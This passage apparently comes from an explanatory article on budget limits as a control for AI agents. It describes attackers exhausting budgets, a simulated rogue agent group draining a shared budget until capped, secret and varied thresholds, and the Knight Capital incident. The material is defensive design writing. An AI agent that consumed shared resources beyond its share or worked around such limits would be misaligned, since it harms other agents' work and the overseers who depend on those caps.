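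An attacker could also exhaust a budget to stop an agent from working. Sahoo warns that an enemy might do this to military agents, and suggests keeping the exact thresholds secret and varying them. Separate budgets for different groups of agents also limit the damage. In the simulation, one rogue group using the shared budget cut another group's completed work to 48%. Capping the rogue group's share raised that figure to 89%.

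*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, describes budgets as useful during incidents because they force an agent to stop, call for help or undo its changes when it might otherwise keep trying things. Knight's staff kept trying things and made the problem worse. The SEC criticised Knight for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have left customers' orders waiting, but each minute it stayed connected cost Knight about $10 million.
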